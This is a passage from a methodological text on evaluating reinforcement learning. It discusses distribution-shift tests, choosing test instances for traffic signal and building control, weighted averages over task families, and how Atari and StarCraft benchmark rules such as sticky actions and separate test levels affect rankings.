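- p(o | s) is the observation mechanism, which changes if someone moves the camera.
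- p(a | s, o) is the policy. It counts as shifted only if its implementation changes, for example when engineers round the network's numbers to fit a cheaper chip. Ordinary learning does not count.
- p(s′ | s, a) is the dynamics.
- p(r | s, a, s′) is the reward mechanism.

A full description also includes whether the change happens between training and use, while the agent is still learning, or both. This classification sometimes differs from the one in RobustRLlib. For example, when a motor distorts a command, Chen and colleagues call it an action shift, while Wibowo and colleagues call it a change in dynamics because the policy chose the same action as before. A paper should therefore name the physical change as well as its category.

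They support their rule with published results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark that changes what an agent sees. When controlling a robot hand, a method called PIE-G lost about 24% of its training performance under easy colour changes and 30% under hard ones. When the camera moved, it lost 17% in the easy setting and 81% in the hard one. Another method, SGQN, lost more than PIE-G under hard colour changes (64%) but less under hard camera changes (43%). PIE-G would therefore have ranked above SGQN in a paper that tested only colour changes, but below it in one that tested only hard camera changes. The percentages are approximate because the team read the training scores off published graphs.

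A rule that limits robustness claims to the exact conditions tested is too strict. If a policy works with gravity at 80% and 90% of normal, it will probably work at 85% too, even if nobody tested that value. Extending the result to a faulty sensor is much riskier. The rule is most useful against broad phrases such as "robust to distribution shift", because readers have to guess what the researchers changed.

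Some agents continue to learn after deployment, so Wibowo and colleagues also measure recovery. Their shift adaptation score (SAS) is

SAS = √(Z_final × Z_end) / [1 + (T/H)(1 − G)(1 − Z_end)]

All performance values, written Z, lie between 0 and 1. Z_end is the performance at the end of the test period, and Z_final is the average performance after the change, adjusted towards the average before the change. T is the time the agent takes to recover to a chosen target, H is the length of the test period, and G is the improvement in performance from the lowest point to the end. The score is high when the agent performs well after the change and recovers quickly.

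The team tested this on a small grid world, with five runs of each algorithm. Partway through training, stationary obstacles began to move. DQN's success rate fell from about 96% to a low of 66%, then recovered to 91% by the end, which gave it an SAS of 0.84. PPO scored 0.39. When the agent's field of view shifted by one square instead, PPO scored 0.73 and DQN 0.53. Scores varied widely between runs, and several other differences between algorithms were small compared with that variation.

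The SAS can be higher for an agent that lost more performance after a change. Suppose two agents both average 0.5 after the change, but one averaged 0.9 before it and the other 0.5. The adjustment gives the first a Z_final of 0.63 and the second 0.50, so the first gets the higher SAS if the other terms are equal. Wibowo and colleagues recommend also publishing the separate components, which are worth reading first.

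They also report the immediate effect of each change, but this measure was uninformative in their experiment. The success rate was a moving average over 50 episodes, so the first episode after the change could move it by at most 0.02, and a sudden, complete failure would have looked almost the same as no effect.

### Who chooses the changes

An objection to all these tests is that the researcher's choice of changes determines much of the result. In the invented example, B has the higher equal-weight average over all three conditions, but if the researcher leaves out the strong change, A leads by 80 to 72.5.

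A shared benchmark prevents researchers from choosing different tests for each method, but its designers still decide which changes to include and how large to make them. In RobustRLlib, for example, DR-SAC trained on three walking robots with gravity, body size and motor strength varying between 90% and 110% of normal. The mildest test level for those robots sets the same factors to 90% or 110%. Plain SAC trained only at 100%, so this level is outside SAC's training range but within DR-SAC's. The more severe levels, which go down to 60% and up to 140%, are outside the training range of both methods.

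The size chosen for each change also affects which kind of change appears most harmful. Changed dynamics unsurprisingly did the most damage in the combined test on Pusher, where the mass of the arm's links ranged from 3% of normal to 32 times normal, while the noise on each sensor reading was only an eighth of that reading's usual spread. Severity levels are also not comparable between tasks, since the mildest level is a 10% change in gravity for Hopper but a 60% loss of motor strength for a robot arm that reaches for a target.

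Measuring how much a disturbance changes the input does not reliably show how much it will affect performance. Chen and colleagues tested a camera-based robot policy trained from demonstrations to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur altered the images by only 13% but reduced performance to a third of its nominal level. Changes in brightness altered the images seven times as much but had almost no effect on performance.

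It is better to base the size of each change on measurements from the real system. In the physical robot's logs for the battery task, commands took effect after 83 milliseconds and had errors of about 0.020 radians. Both values fell at the second of the four test levels, so the first level was milder than ordinary operation and the third and fourth were more severe. This makes the results much easier to interpret. However, the test measured how closely the simulated robot followed recorded movements, not whether it inserted the battery.

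An applied team could use maintenance records, sensor calibrations and weather data to set one test level at a typical value and another at a value that occurs on one day in a hundred, then weight the average by the observed frequencies. It should fix these choices before it sees any results. The records would also show which changes tend to occur together. For example, a heatwave can raise the outdoor temperature and strain a building's cooling plant on the same afternoon, so a test that varies the two independently would produce this combination too rarely.

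Records cannot cover events that have never happened, and a new building has no records. Tests beyond the measured range are still useful if researchers report them separately and state where the policy fails. Suppose a robot policy fails once commands arrive 150 milliseconds late. An owner who has logged delays of 83 milliseconds has some margin, but an owner whose network adds 200 milliseconds knows not to use the policy.

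## One test case or the whole range of cases

Traffic signal control covers thousands of problems, because junctions differ in lanes, speed limits and traffic. Each combination is one instance of the task, and together they form the task family. Applied studies often train and test on one or a few instances and draw conclusions about the whole family. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 study by a team at MIT, calls this problem task underspecification, since the task's name does not determine which MDP the agent must solve.

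A claim about a family of instances can refer to either policy generalisation or method generalisation. Policy generalisation means that one trained policy works in many instances without further training. Method generalisation, which the MIT team calls algorithmic generalisation, means that a method produces a good policy in each instance when trained there from scratch. With policy generalisation, a city with 2,000 junctions can train one policy and copy it. With method generalisation, the city needs 2,000 simulated junctions and at least 2,000 training runs.

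Success with a separate policy for each junction does not imply success with one policy across all of them, or vice versa. Policies that each work well at their own junction may fail at others. A policy trained on a mixture of junctions might cope with a very busy one where training from scratch fails, because an agent that starts there never gets the queues short enough to learn which decisions are good.

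### How researchers choose an instance

The MIT team studied method generalisation, so they trained a separate policy on each instance. They describe three common ways of choosing the instance for a study:

- A random instance is a more or less arbitrary choice, such as one junction from a city.
- A generic instance has typical properties, such as a standard model of cancer progression for an agent that plans chemotherapy.
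- A simplified instance leaves out a difficulty, such as measurement error for an agent that optimises chemical reactions.

One study tested how much the choice of test case matters by training PPO, TRPO and TD3 on five versions of each of three control tasks: flying a drone through an obstacle course, swinging up a pendulum and making a jointed robot swim. The simplified versions generally gave the best scores. The gaps between methods also changed between versions. PPO and TRPO did equally well on the simplified drone course, but on another course PPO led by about 0.75, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal.

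PPO failed to learn some versions of the tasks, although the researchers had checked that all of them were solvable. On two of the five drone courses, training settled on a policy that kept crashing into the same obstacle. The researchers suspect that designers sometimes fit the reward to one version of a task. The pendulum's reward, for example, penalizes torque, and a penalty that suits a light pendulum may discourage the agent from lifting a heavy one.

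The next families of test cases were larger, with 576 versions of balancing a pole on a cart, 180 of the pendulum and 120 of HalfCheetah. On the standard pole-balancing task, four algorithms had perfect scores. Across the family, PPO solved 61% of the versions perfectly and TRPO 56%, while the other two did much worse. On the pendulum, TRPO had the best score on the standard version, but SAC was best across the family. On HalfCheetah, only third and fourth place changed between the standard version and the family.

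These families are artificial. In the pole-balancing family, gravity ranges from almost zero to twice the Earth's, and the longest pole is 100 times as long as the shortest. Nobody needs a single controller that works across these ranges, so the 61% does not measure practical usefulness. Road junctions make a better test because a real city determines which instances belong to the family.

### The traffic signal results

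*Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2021) introduced RESCO, a benchmark with simulated road networks from Cologne and Ingolstadt. Each city has three tasks: a single junction, a corridor and a district. Two of the learned controllers, IDQN and IPPO, place an independent agent at each junction and train it with DQN and PPO respectively.

Whether IPPO or IDQN did better depended on the junction. IPPO had the lower average delay at the single Ingolstadt junction (19.9 seconds, against 21.5 for IDQN), but IDQN had the lower delay at the single Cologne junction (26.1 seconds, against 55.1 for IPPO). These figures come from the best training episode, averaged over five seeds, so they make unstable methods look better than they are. IPPO failed to converge on two of the other tasks.

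Performance on artificial road networks was a poor predictor of performance on realistic ones. FMA2C is a learned controller that coordinates neighbouring junctions. On a regular grid modelled on the one in its original paper, it had 44% less delay than IDQN, but IDQN had less delay on all six realistic tasks.

*The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested six traffic signal controllers from RESCO on 164 junctions based on data from Salt Lake City (an appendix gives the number as 345). Four were learned: IDQN, IPPO, and two versions of MPLight, which trains one shared network to balance the queues before and after each junction. The other two were conventional: a fixed-time plan with fine-tuned timings, and MaxPressure, which gives a green light to the movements with the largest difference between the queue before the junction and the queue after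 it.

The team divided each controller's average delay per vehicle by the delay under an untuned fixed-time plan, so a score above 1 is worse than the untuned plan. They weighted the junctions by how often each kind occurs in the region. IPPO scored 0.84 on the single Ingolstadt junction, but 1.7 over the Salt Lake City family, where it came last. Both conventional controllers beat all four learned ones.

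This is strong evidence that testing on one junction gave a misleading picture of these controllers, but weaker evidence about the value of reinforcement learning for traffic signals. The team warns against using it as an argument against the approach. IPPO was already unstable in RESCO, and the study omits repeated seeds and hyperparameter tuning. Some of the increase from 0.84 to 1.7 may therefore come from failed runs that an engineer would notice in the simulator and repeat. The study also tests junctions individually, so a controller designed to coordinate neighbouring junctions cannot do so.

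The later paper *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) partly revises the result. It compares several of the same controllers on an artificial grid and on a network of 21 junctions in Ingolstadt, with simulated incidents blocking some lanes. The table gives average travel times in seconds. The last row is the team's own controller, which learns to predict traffic and plans with those predictions.

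| Controller | Grid, mild incident | Grid, severe incident | Ingolstadt, average of five scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 292 | 349 | 333 |
| MaxPressure | 162 | 282 | 310 |
| IDQN | 152 | 573 | 308 |
| IPPO | 160 | 341 | 323 |
| MPLight | 161 | 233 | 340 |
| FMA2C | 214 | 277 | 313 |
| GNN-MPC | 139 | 208 | 233 |

The fixed-time plan no longer beats every learned controller. All of them were faster than it on the grid with a mild incident, and most were faster in Ingolstadt. But the rankings still depend heavily on the test case. Among the older controllers, IDQN was the fastest on the grid with a mild incident and the slowest with a severe one. MPLight beat MaxPressure on the grid but lost to the fixed-time plan in Ingolstadt. Nguyen and colleagues trained only one model per learned method, so luck in training may explain some of these reversals. They also used the test results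 to choose between two ways of training each older learned controller, which favours those controllers.

Other recent successes come from a single junction. *LightSim* (2026) introduces a fast traffic simulator and reports that DQN and PPO reduced average delay to zero, compared with 0.67 seconds for the fixed-time plan and 1.09 seconds for MaxPressure. Traffic was so light that every controller was close to perfect, so the test shows little about how they would compare at a busy junction. None of these later studies covers a whole city's range of junctions, so they do not show how today's learned controllers would rank in Salt Lake City.

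### Averaging over a family

The MIT team defines a method's overall performance on a task as a weighted average:

E = Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is the method's score on instance i, and pᵢ is a weight for the importance of that instance. The weights sum to 1. In the invented example below, the weights are shares of a city's junctions, and the scores are delays relative to an untuned fixed-time plan.

| Junction type | Share of junctions | Score | Share × score |
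|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.78 |
| Large | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| All | 1.0 | | 1.31 |

A paper that tested only a small junction would report a 20% reduction in delay. Over the whole city, the learned controller's average score is 1.31, which means it performs worse than an untuned plan.

The weights can change this conclusion. In a town where 80% of junctions are small, 10% medium and 10% large, the same controller would average 0.92 and look like an improvement. Weighting by share of junctions may also be wrong, because a quiet junction then counts as much as one with ten times the traffic. A city that wants to reduce the total time lost by drivers would weight each junction by its total delay under the existing plan. When the MIT team applied five random sets of weights to the pole-balancing family, PPO came first with one set and last with another.

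The average also assumes that the city uses the same controller everywhere. If engineers installed the learned controller only at small junctions and kept the untuned plan elsewhere, the average would be 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.98. This is a small improvement, and engineers could find it only if the study reported a score for each junction type. The team recommends publishing a performance profile across the instances instead of the average alone.

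### Sampling instances

Few teams can train every method on every instance, so most choose a sample. A small sample can easily leave out an important type of instance. If 10% of a city's junctions have an awkward layout, a random sample of five junctions will contain none of them 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Additional seeds do not solve this problem. Suppose researchers draw m instances at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and train n times on each. The variance of their estimate of the family average is approximately

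B/m + W/(mn)

where B is the variance of the true scores between instances and W is the variance between runs on the same instance. More runs per instance reduce only the second term. In an invented case, both standard deviations are 0.2 and the team can afford 100 runs. Five junctions with 20 seeds each give a standard error of about 0.09. One hundred junctions with one seed each give about 0.03. The disadvantage of using a single seed is that nobody can tell a difficult junction from an unlucky run, so a study that wants to explain its failures still needs to repeat some of them.

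The MIT team compared three ways of choosing a sample:

- Drawing instances according to their frequency, with repeats allowed, gave roughly correct estimates on average, but they varied widely from one sample to another.
- Drawing without repeats, then weighting each score by the instance's frequency, could give biased estimates. In the traffic study, methods looked too good when difficult junctions were rare and too bad when they were common. A likely reason is that common instances count twice, because they are more likely to enter the sample and also receive more weight once they are in it.
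- Clustering groups instances with similar features, such as lane counts and traffic levels. The researchers train on the instance nearest the centre of each group and give it the weight of the whole group. This was usually the most accurate option.

Even clustering worked consistently well only when the sample contained at least half the family. For 164 junctions, that means training each method on at least 82. Clustering can also work poorly when two junctions have similar features but differ in difficulty, and researchers do not know which junctions will cause failures until they have trained on them.

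### Thousands of buildings

Research on building control has also relied on single test cases. Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues write in *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024) that most current approaches are over-optimised for specific buildings. Their benchmark includes recorded data from 11 real buildings and a generator of artificial ones, and they compared policies in 18 generated buildings under six weather scenarios. But when they trained SAC and another algorithm to improve on an existing controller, they used a model of only one building.

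*Building2Building*, released in July 2026, contains 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 of each of six types. The commercial buildings are spread over 16 locations in North America and vary in size, windows, insulation and air leakage. The houses represent the housing stock of Québec. A house has two controls and a medium-sized office has 36.

The benchmark's reactive controller adjusts airflow in response to each zone's temperature error and changes the supply air temperature when demand rises or falls. The researchers tuned it for each combination of building type and climate zone. An agent's score is its return divided by this controller's. Both returns are negative sums of penalties, so a score below 1 means the agent outperformed the controller.

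Method generalisation was tested by training PPO separately in eight buildings of each type, with the same hyperparameters throughout. The table shows the results in two seasons, when the task was to keep every zone at 21 °C with no penalty for using energy.

| Building type | Median score in each season | Wins for PPO, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Small office | 0.95 and 0.47 | 12 |
| Fast-food restaurant | 0.26 and 1.12 | 8 |
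| House | 0.09 and 3.23 | 8 |
| Medium office | 2.80 and 1.65 | 3 |
| Warehouse | 1.03 and 2.32 | 3 |
| Retail store | 2.42 and 2.62 | 0 |

PPO won 34 of the 96 comparisons. A study of only one small office would probably have reported a success, while a study of only one shop would probably have reported a failure. PPO won in all eight houses in one season and in none of them in the other. Unlike PPO, the reactive controller was tuned for each building type and climate, so retuning PPO might change some of these results. But better results after retuning would not support a claim that PPO works across buildings with one group of settings.

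A second experiment compared this kind of specialist with policies meant for many houses. The researchers trained one specialist in each of 100 test houses. They also trained two general agents that moved to a different training house after every episode, one of which also received facts such as the floor area and year of construction. The specialists had the best median score. The general agent with the extra information came second, which suggests that knowing the type of house helps a policy adapt. Both general agents usually kept the temperature near the target but failed in a few houses, while the specialists did consistently well.

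The researchers also trained a single policy on shops, restaurants, small offices and medium offices. In 20 buildings outside the training set, it beat the reactive controller in some but not in others. The paper gives no results for the benchmark's harder tests, such as training in shops and then controlling warehouses, so it does not show how much worse the policy would perform after such a transfer.

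Policies for many road junctions have had similar difficulties. Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024) modelled 16,334 junctions in ten US cities for *IntersectionZoo*, a later benchmark from the MIT group. The task is eco-driving, in which the agent controls the acceleration of some cars to reduce emissions from all traffic. They used four algorithms to train policies for the 282 junctions of Salt Lake City and the 621 of Atlanta, with a third of the vehicles under the agent's control. Every algorithm had many failures, in which emissions were higher or fewer vehicles got through than with human-like driving.

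These failures occurred in the city where the policies had trained, so differences between cities cannot explain them. Policies from two of the algorithms also performed poorly when the researchers moved them from Salt Lake City to Atlanta without retraining. Specialists trained at individual junctions, like the specialists in the houses, would help show whether the task is hard to learn or whether a single policy struggles to cover so many junctions.

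### When one site is enough

A study of one site can be enough for the owner of one office, who needs a controller for their own building and has no interest in the other 5,999. It can show that a particular policy beats a particular baseline there and, if the researchers repeat the training, that the method works reliably at that site. Success at one site may justify a trial at another, but it does not establish that the method would work there, or that it is the best method for the task in general.

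Even a single site presents many cases, because its traffic or occupancy changes. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, trained PPO to control one hypothetical four-way junction. The baseline was an actuated controller, which extends or ends a green light according to the vehicles it detects. The researchers optimised its timings for each traffic pattern in the test.

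A PPO agent trained on one traffic pattern reduced delay on that pattern by 11% to 30%, depending on the direction of travel. It also did well on a similar pattern, but on a very different one, eastbound traffic waited longer than with the actuated controller. A second agent, trained on three patterns, beat the actuated controller for most movements on this unfamiliar pattern, although two lightly used left turns became slightly slower. The two agents performed about equally well on the original pattern, but the second took about 1,250 episodes to stabilise, while the first took fewer than 500.

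A study of one site needs to cover the range of conditions expected there, and its conclusions should not extend to other sites. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports that a learned controller reduced delay at one urban junction by 46.3% compared with a fixed-time plan and by 34.4% compared with an actuated controller. It also reports generalisation across days, which is useful evidence for that junction's operator. Its broader claim of generalisation "in realistic urban traffic settings" would need tests at other junctions. A one-site paper can still help engineers elsewhere if it describes the junction's layout, traffic levels and turning movements in enough detail for them to compare it with their own.

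## How benchmark rules shape the results

A benchmark is a set of tasks and the rules for running them. The rules cover how an episode starts and ends, how much randomness there is, which actions the agent can take, how long it trains, how researchers put scores from different tasks on one scale, and whether test conditions differ from training conditions. Changing one of these rules can raise or lower scores, and sometimes changes which method ranks first.

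The Arcade Learning Environment, first released in 2013, is the best-documented example of how benchmark rules shape results. It connects agents to an emulator of the Atari 2600 games console. Researchers use the same set of about 60 games, but often under different rules.

### The rules of an Atari game

The table lists common settings, most of which Castro describes, and some alternatives. A frame is one screen image, and the console draws 60 per second.

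| Rule | Common setting | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Frame skipping | Each action lasts 4 frames | 5 frames, in early experiments |
| Frame stacking | The agent receives the last 4 observations | More or fewer |
| Start | A random wait of 0 to 30 steps (no-ops) | The same start every time |
| Actions | Only those with distinct effects in that game | All 18 |
| End of a training episode | The game is over | The player loses a life |
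| Rewards in training | Clipped to between −1 and 1 | The game's own points |
| Randomness | A 25% chance of repeating the last action | None |
| Training length | 200 million frames | 400,000 frames |

Frame skipping reduces the number of decisions an agent makes, so a training run of 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play, contains 50 million decisions. Frame stacking supplies information that a single image lacks, such as the direction in which a ball is moving. Castro concludes that the screen image is only a partial observation of the state, and that these settings are different ways of dealing with the missing information.

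To measure the effect of benchmark rules, Castro trained DQN with five seeds per setting. In a test on five games, changing the number of frames skipped or stacked had a large effect on DQN's scores. Reducing the action set or ending episodes at the loss of a life could also change the scores considerably. If two papers used different settings, a reader could mistake the effect of the settings for an improvement in the algorithm.

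The rule about lives is especially easy to miss because its default differs between popular software libraries. CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end a training episode when the player loses a life, while Dopamine and Gymnasium end it only when the game is over. Ending episodes when a life is lost may teach an agent to protect its lives, but *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that it can also lower performance. The paper recommends ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because this uses less game-specific information.

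The reduced action set also gives the agent a hint about the game by leaving out redundant actions. The joystick has nine positions, each with or without the fire button, but in Phoenix only eight of these 18 actions differ in effect. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), the reduced set for some games changed between versions of the standard library, which made a result on Breakout hard to reproduce. A paper therefore needs to state the library version as well as the settings.

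### Which tasks, for how long, and on what scale

Few researchers run every Atari game. When Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on different subsets of the games, with five seeds each, the ranking changed dramatically from one subset to another.

StarCraft research has the same problem. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent controls one unit, and the team fights small battles against an army run by the game. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues reanalysed the benchmark's original data in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022). The data contained five runs each of four algorithms on 14 maps. Two of the algorithms, VDN and QMIX, combine the agents' separate estimates of future reward into one estimate for the team. VDN adds them up, and QMIX uses a more flexible formula.

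In a reanalysis by Gorsane and colleagues, QMIX clearly performed better and learned faster than VDN over all 14 maps. On a subset of two easy, two medium and two hard maps, the two algorithms performed equally well, and VDN learned faster. Such a subset would have looked normal among the 75 papers they surveyed. The reanalysis reports only one of the 3,003 possible six-map subsets, so it doesn't show how often QMIX's lead disappears, but it does show why researchers should choose their maps before they see the results. Gorsane and colleagues want the benchmark's designers to specify a compulsory set.

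Benchmark designers can also introduce bias through the games they choose. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, criticises the selection of the 26 games in Atari 100k because the benchmark's designers favoured games on which their own algorithm or Rainbow did well. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) tested its algorithm, BBF, on the 29 games left out. These were much harder for BBF, and harder still for DQN, which is older than the benchmark. The selection may therefore inflate scores in general, but there is no sign that BBF's designers fitted it to the 26 games.

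Rankings also depend on the length of training. Algorithms such as C51 and IQN, which estimate the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average, do well after 200 million frames. When Korkmaz trained seven algorithms for 100,000 steps, the dueling network, a simpler design from 2016, had a median human-normalised score of 0.23, compared with 0.09 for C51 and 0.05 for IQN. By mean score, C51 was slightly ahead of the dueling network, at 0.31 to 0.29, so the choice between median and mean also affects the ranking.

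The theory of linear models suggests why the order can reverse. Over K episodes of fixed length, the total shortfall from the best possible return grows roughly as

d√K + √d × I × K

where d is the number of features in the model and I measures the error caused by the model's limited ability to represent the task. A small model has fewer features to learn, so it starts well, but its larger error adds up. In an invented example, a small model has d = 10 and I = 0.01, and a large one has d = 100 and I = 0.0001. After 10,000 episodes, the formula gives about 1,300 for the small model and 10,000 for the large one. After 100 million episodes, it gives 3.3 million for the small model and 1.1 million for the large one. The formula describes the worst case for linear models, so it makes a reversal plausible for neural networks but does not prove that this is the cause.

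*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), which introduced the Atari 100k benchmark, reports that its algorithm had an advantage at 100,000 steps but was only level with PPO by 500,000. An engineer with a fast simulator therefore needs comparisons after long training, while one whose agent must learn in a real building needs them after short training.

The scale on which researchers combine scores can also affect how methods rank. Human-normalised Atari scores depend on how well the games tester for the 2015 DQN paper played. If the tester barely beat random play in a game, a small gain in points becomes a large gain in the normalised score. Gorsane and colleagues recommend scaling the returns on each task so that the lowest among the compared methods is 0 and the highest is 1. This needs no human player, but it makes each method's score depend on the other methods in the comparison.

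Suppose a benchmark rescales the scores on each task so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then averages them across tasks. Method A scores 100 and 40 on two tasks, and method B scores 50 and 100. If a third method scores 0 and 40, A averages 0.50 and B averages 0.75. If the third method instead scores 50 and 0, A averages 0.70 and B averages 0.50. The ranking of A and B therefore depends on the scores of a weaker third method. Fixing the limits for each task in advance avoids this.

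### Memorised action sequences

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same game. An agent can therefore get a high score by repeating a good sequence of actions without using the screen. Engineers call this open-loop control, as opposed to closed-loop control, in which the policy responds to its observations.

Machado and colleagues used an algorithm called the Brute to demonstrate the problem. The Brute records the sequences of actions it has tried and the rewards that followed, repeats the best sequence so far, and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier test, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

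The remedy was sticky actions, which give the emulator a 25% chance at every frame of repeating its last action instead of carrying out the agent's new one. If the agent chooses an action every four frames, the new action starts on time in 75% of cases and fails to start at all in only 0.4% (0.25⁴). A closed-loop policy can usually correct for such short delays. The Brute follows a fixed sequence of actions, so it cannot correct for them, and one late action may lead to a situation that the sequence does not fit. The chance that 20 changes of action in a row all start on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

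The table shows average scores after 50 million frames of training, with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 62% of its score on every game, while DQN's score changed by at most 11%. A third method, which used hand-designed features instead of a deep network, lost 1% to 19%. *Dopamine* (2018) found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, but Rainbow stayed ahead.

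Other sources of randomness work less well than sticky actions. Random waits at the start change only the first state, and in Freeway they have no effect. The rest of the game is as predictable as before, so algorithms like the Brute still do well. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones disrupts memorised sequences, but it can also ruin a good policy. In Q\*bert, for example, a single random action can make the agent jump off the pyramid and lose a life. Sticky actions only repeat the agent's previous move, and are unlikely to do so for long, so an agent near the edge can reduce this risk by releasing the joystick early.

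### Policies that ignore their observations

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) found that memorised sequences of actions could also win StarCraft battles. They trained policies with QMIX and MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, but let each agent observe only the time step and its own identity number. The algorithms could use the full state of the battle during training, but the resulting policies had no information about friends or enemies. On several maps, the MAPPO policies won as often as policies with normal observations. On others, they did worse but still had high win rates. There were only four maps on which neither algorithm learned a good policy this way.

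SMACv2 draws each team's unit types and starting positions at random in every episode. It also uses the units' real sight and attack ranges, which makes the unit types differ more. An open-loop policy could not learn to play any of the new maps well. The leading algorithms also did worse than on the original SMAC maps, with very low win rates when 20 agents faced 23 enemies. Each algorithm was run with only three seeds, but luck is unlikely to explain why the open-loop policy failed on every map.

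Randomness makes observations necessary, but a policy may still do well without memory. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) compared policies with and without memory in 37 widely used multi-agent scenarios, with ten seeds each. Memory significantly improved performance in 16 (43%). Five of the other 21 come from a cooking game in which the agents can see everything, so memory could not help. Memory also failed to help in the card game Hanabi, which depends on hidden cards, because the algorithms did not learn to use it. When memory brings no benefit, the reason can therefore be the algorithm as well as the task.

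In the same audit, Tessera and colleagues checked whether one agent's private information helped predict another agent's actions. It did on six of nine maps in the style of the original SMAC and on two of three in the style of SMACv2. The redesign may not have made private information more important, as intended, though three maps are too few to be sure. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) found that agents could learn to ignore their observations entirely, but that the same methods learned to use them when the task required it, which supports the view that task design matters.

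An open-loop policy can work well. A thermostat schedule is open-loop if it depends only on the time of day. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) presents a method for making robots walk with rhythmic joint movements calculated in advance, using only tens of parameters. A simple controller converts these movements into motor forces. The method worked on a real robot without special preparation, while deep reinforcement learning policies failed. Applied researchers can use the same idea as a test by training a second policy that observes only the clock. If it scores almost as well as the full policy, the benchmark provides little evidence that the full policy responds usefully to its sensors.

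### Separate training and test levels

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents could memorise the randomly generated mazes they trained in, and that sticky actions and random starts often failed to prevent this. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on one level of a game called Zelda came close to the maximum score there, but often scored below random play on new levels. By contrast, *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that agents in simulated environments generalised well when their training was varied enough.

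Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how the number of training levels in one game affected agents' performance on new levels. In the game, CoinRun, the agent must pass obstacles to reach a coin, and a program can generate as many levels as needed. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same program. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, agents did substantially better on the training levels than on the new ones, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000. Agents that met a new level in every episode did best.

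*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended this approach to 16 games, known as Procgen. Closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many of the games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also raised the training score. The researchers suggest that the mixture of easy and hard levels acts as a natural curriculum.

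In one experiment that resembled ordinary Atari training, each episode started on the same first level, and an agent that completed a level moved on to the next in a fixed order. In most games, agents became good at the first several levels, so training scores alone would have suggested steady progress. A test with the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

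Procgen uses the same program to generate its training and test levels, so it tests whether a policy works on new levels of the same kind but not whether it works under other conditions.

Separate tests are still not universal. Gorsane and colleagues observed in 2022 that SMAC researchers commonly tested policies on the same map they were trained on. Castro wrote in 2025 that researchers had become less likely to tune their algorithms on one set of games and report results on another. Some newer benchmarks, such as *Building2Building*, provide separate tests.

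### The case for fixed benchmarks

Fixed benchmarks eventually become saturated: the best methods score so high that there is little room to measure further progress. By 2021, the best published win rates on most of the 14 popular SMAC maps were at or close to 100%. BBF reached human-level performance on Atari 100k with about two hours of play per game.

Castro argues that Atari is still useful for studying how algorithms work. Researchers know the games well, which makes unusual results easier to notice. Professional designers made the games for human players, so they are less likely to favour a particular algorithm than games written by researchers. These are good reasons to keep using Atari for controlled experiments, but another small gain in the average score would be weak evidence of how an algorithm will perform on a new task.

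Fixed tasks also make it easier to compare results between papers. Gorsane and colleagues note the concern that generated levels can make research less precise, and accept that fixed sets are sometimes better for small, careful steps. Differences between levels add to the variation between runs, so researchers may need more data to detect the same improvement. Compute is also a constraint. Training PPO on one Procgen game at the standard length took about 24 hours on a GPU, so five seeds on all 16 games would take about 1,920 GPU-hours. The easy version takes about 3 hours per game, or about 240 GPU-hours in total.

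Benchmark designers can vary levels and still keep results comparable by publishing fixed lists of training and test levels for every team to use. Researchers who repeatedly choose methods by their test scores will gradually fit those methods to the test levels, so the designers need to replace the test list from time to time.

Variation matters more in an applied study than in a study of how an algorithm works. If a building simulator repeats the same weather and occupancy in every episode, an agent can learn a timetable for that one year, much as the Brute learned a sequence of actions for one game. The team could train on several recorded years and keep others for the final test. This takes little extra work when the records already exist, and the team can still test every controller on the same years.

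## The strength of the methods compared against

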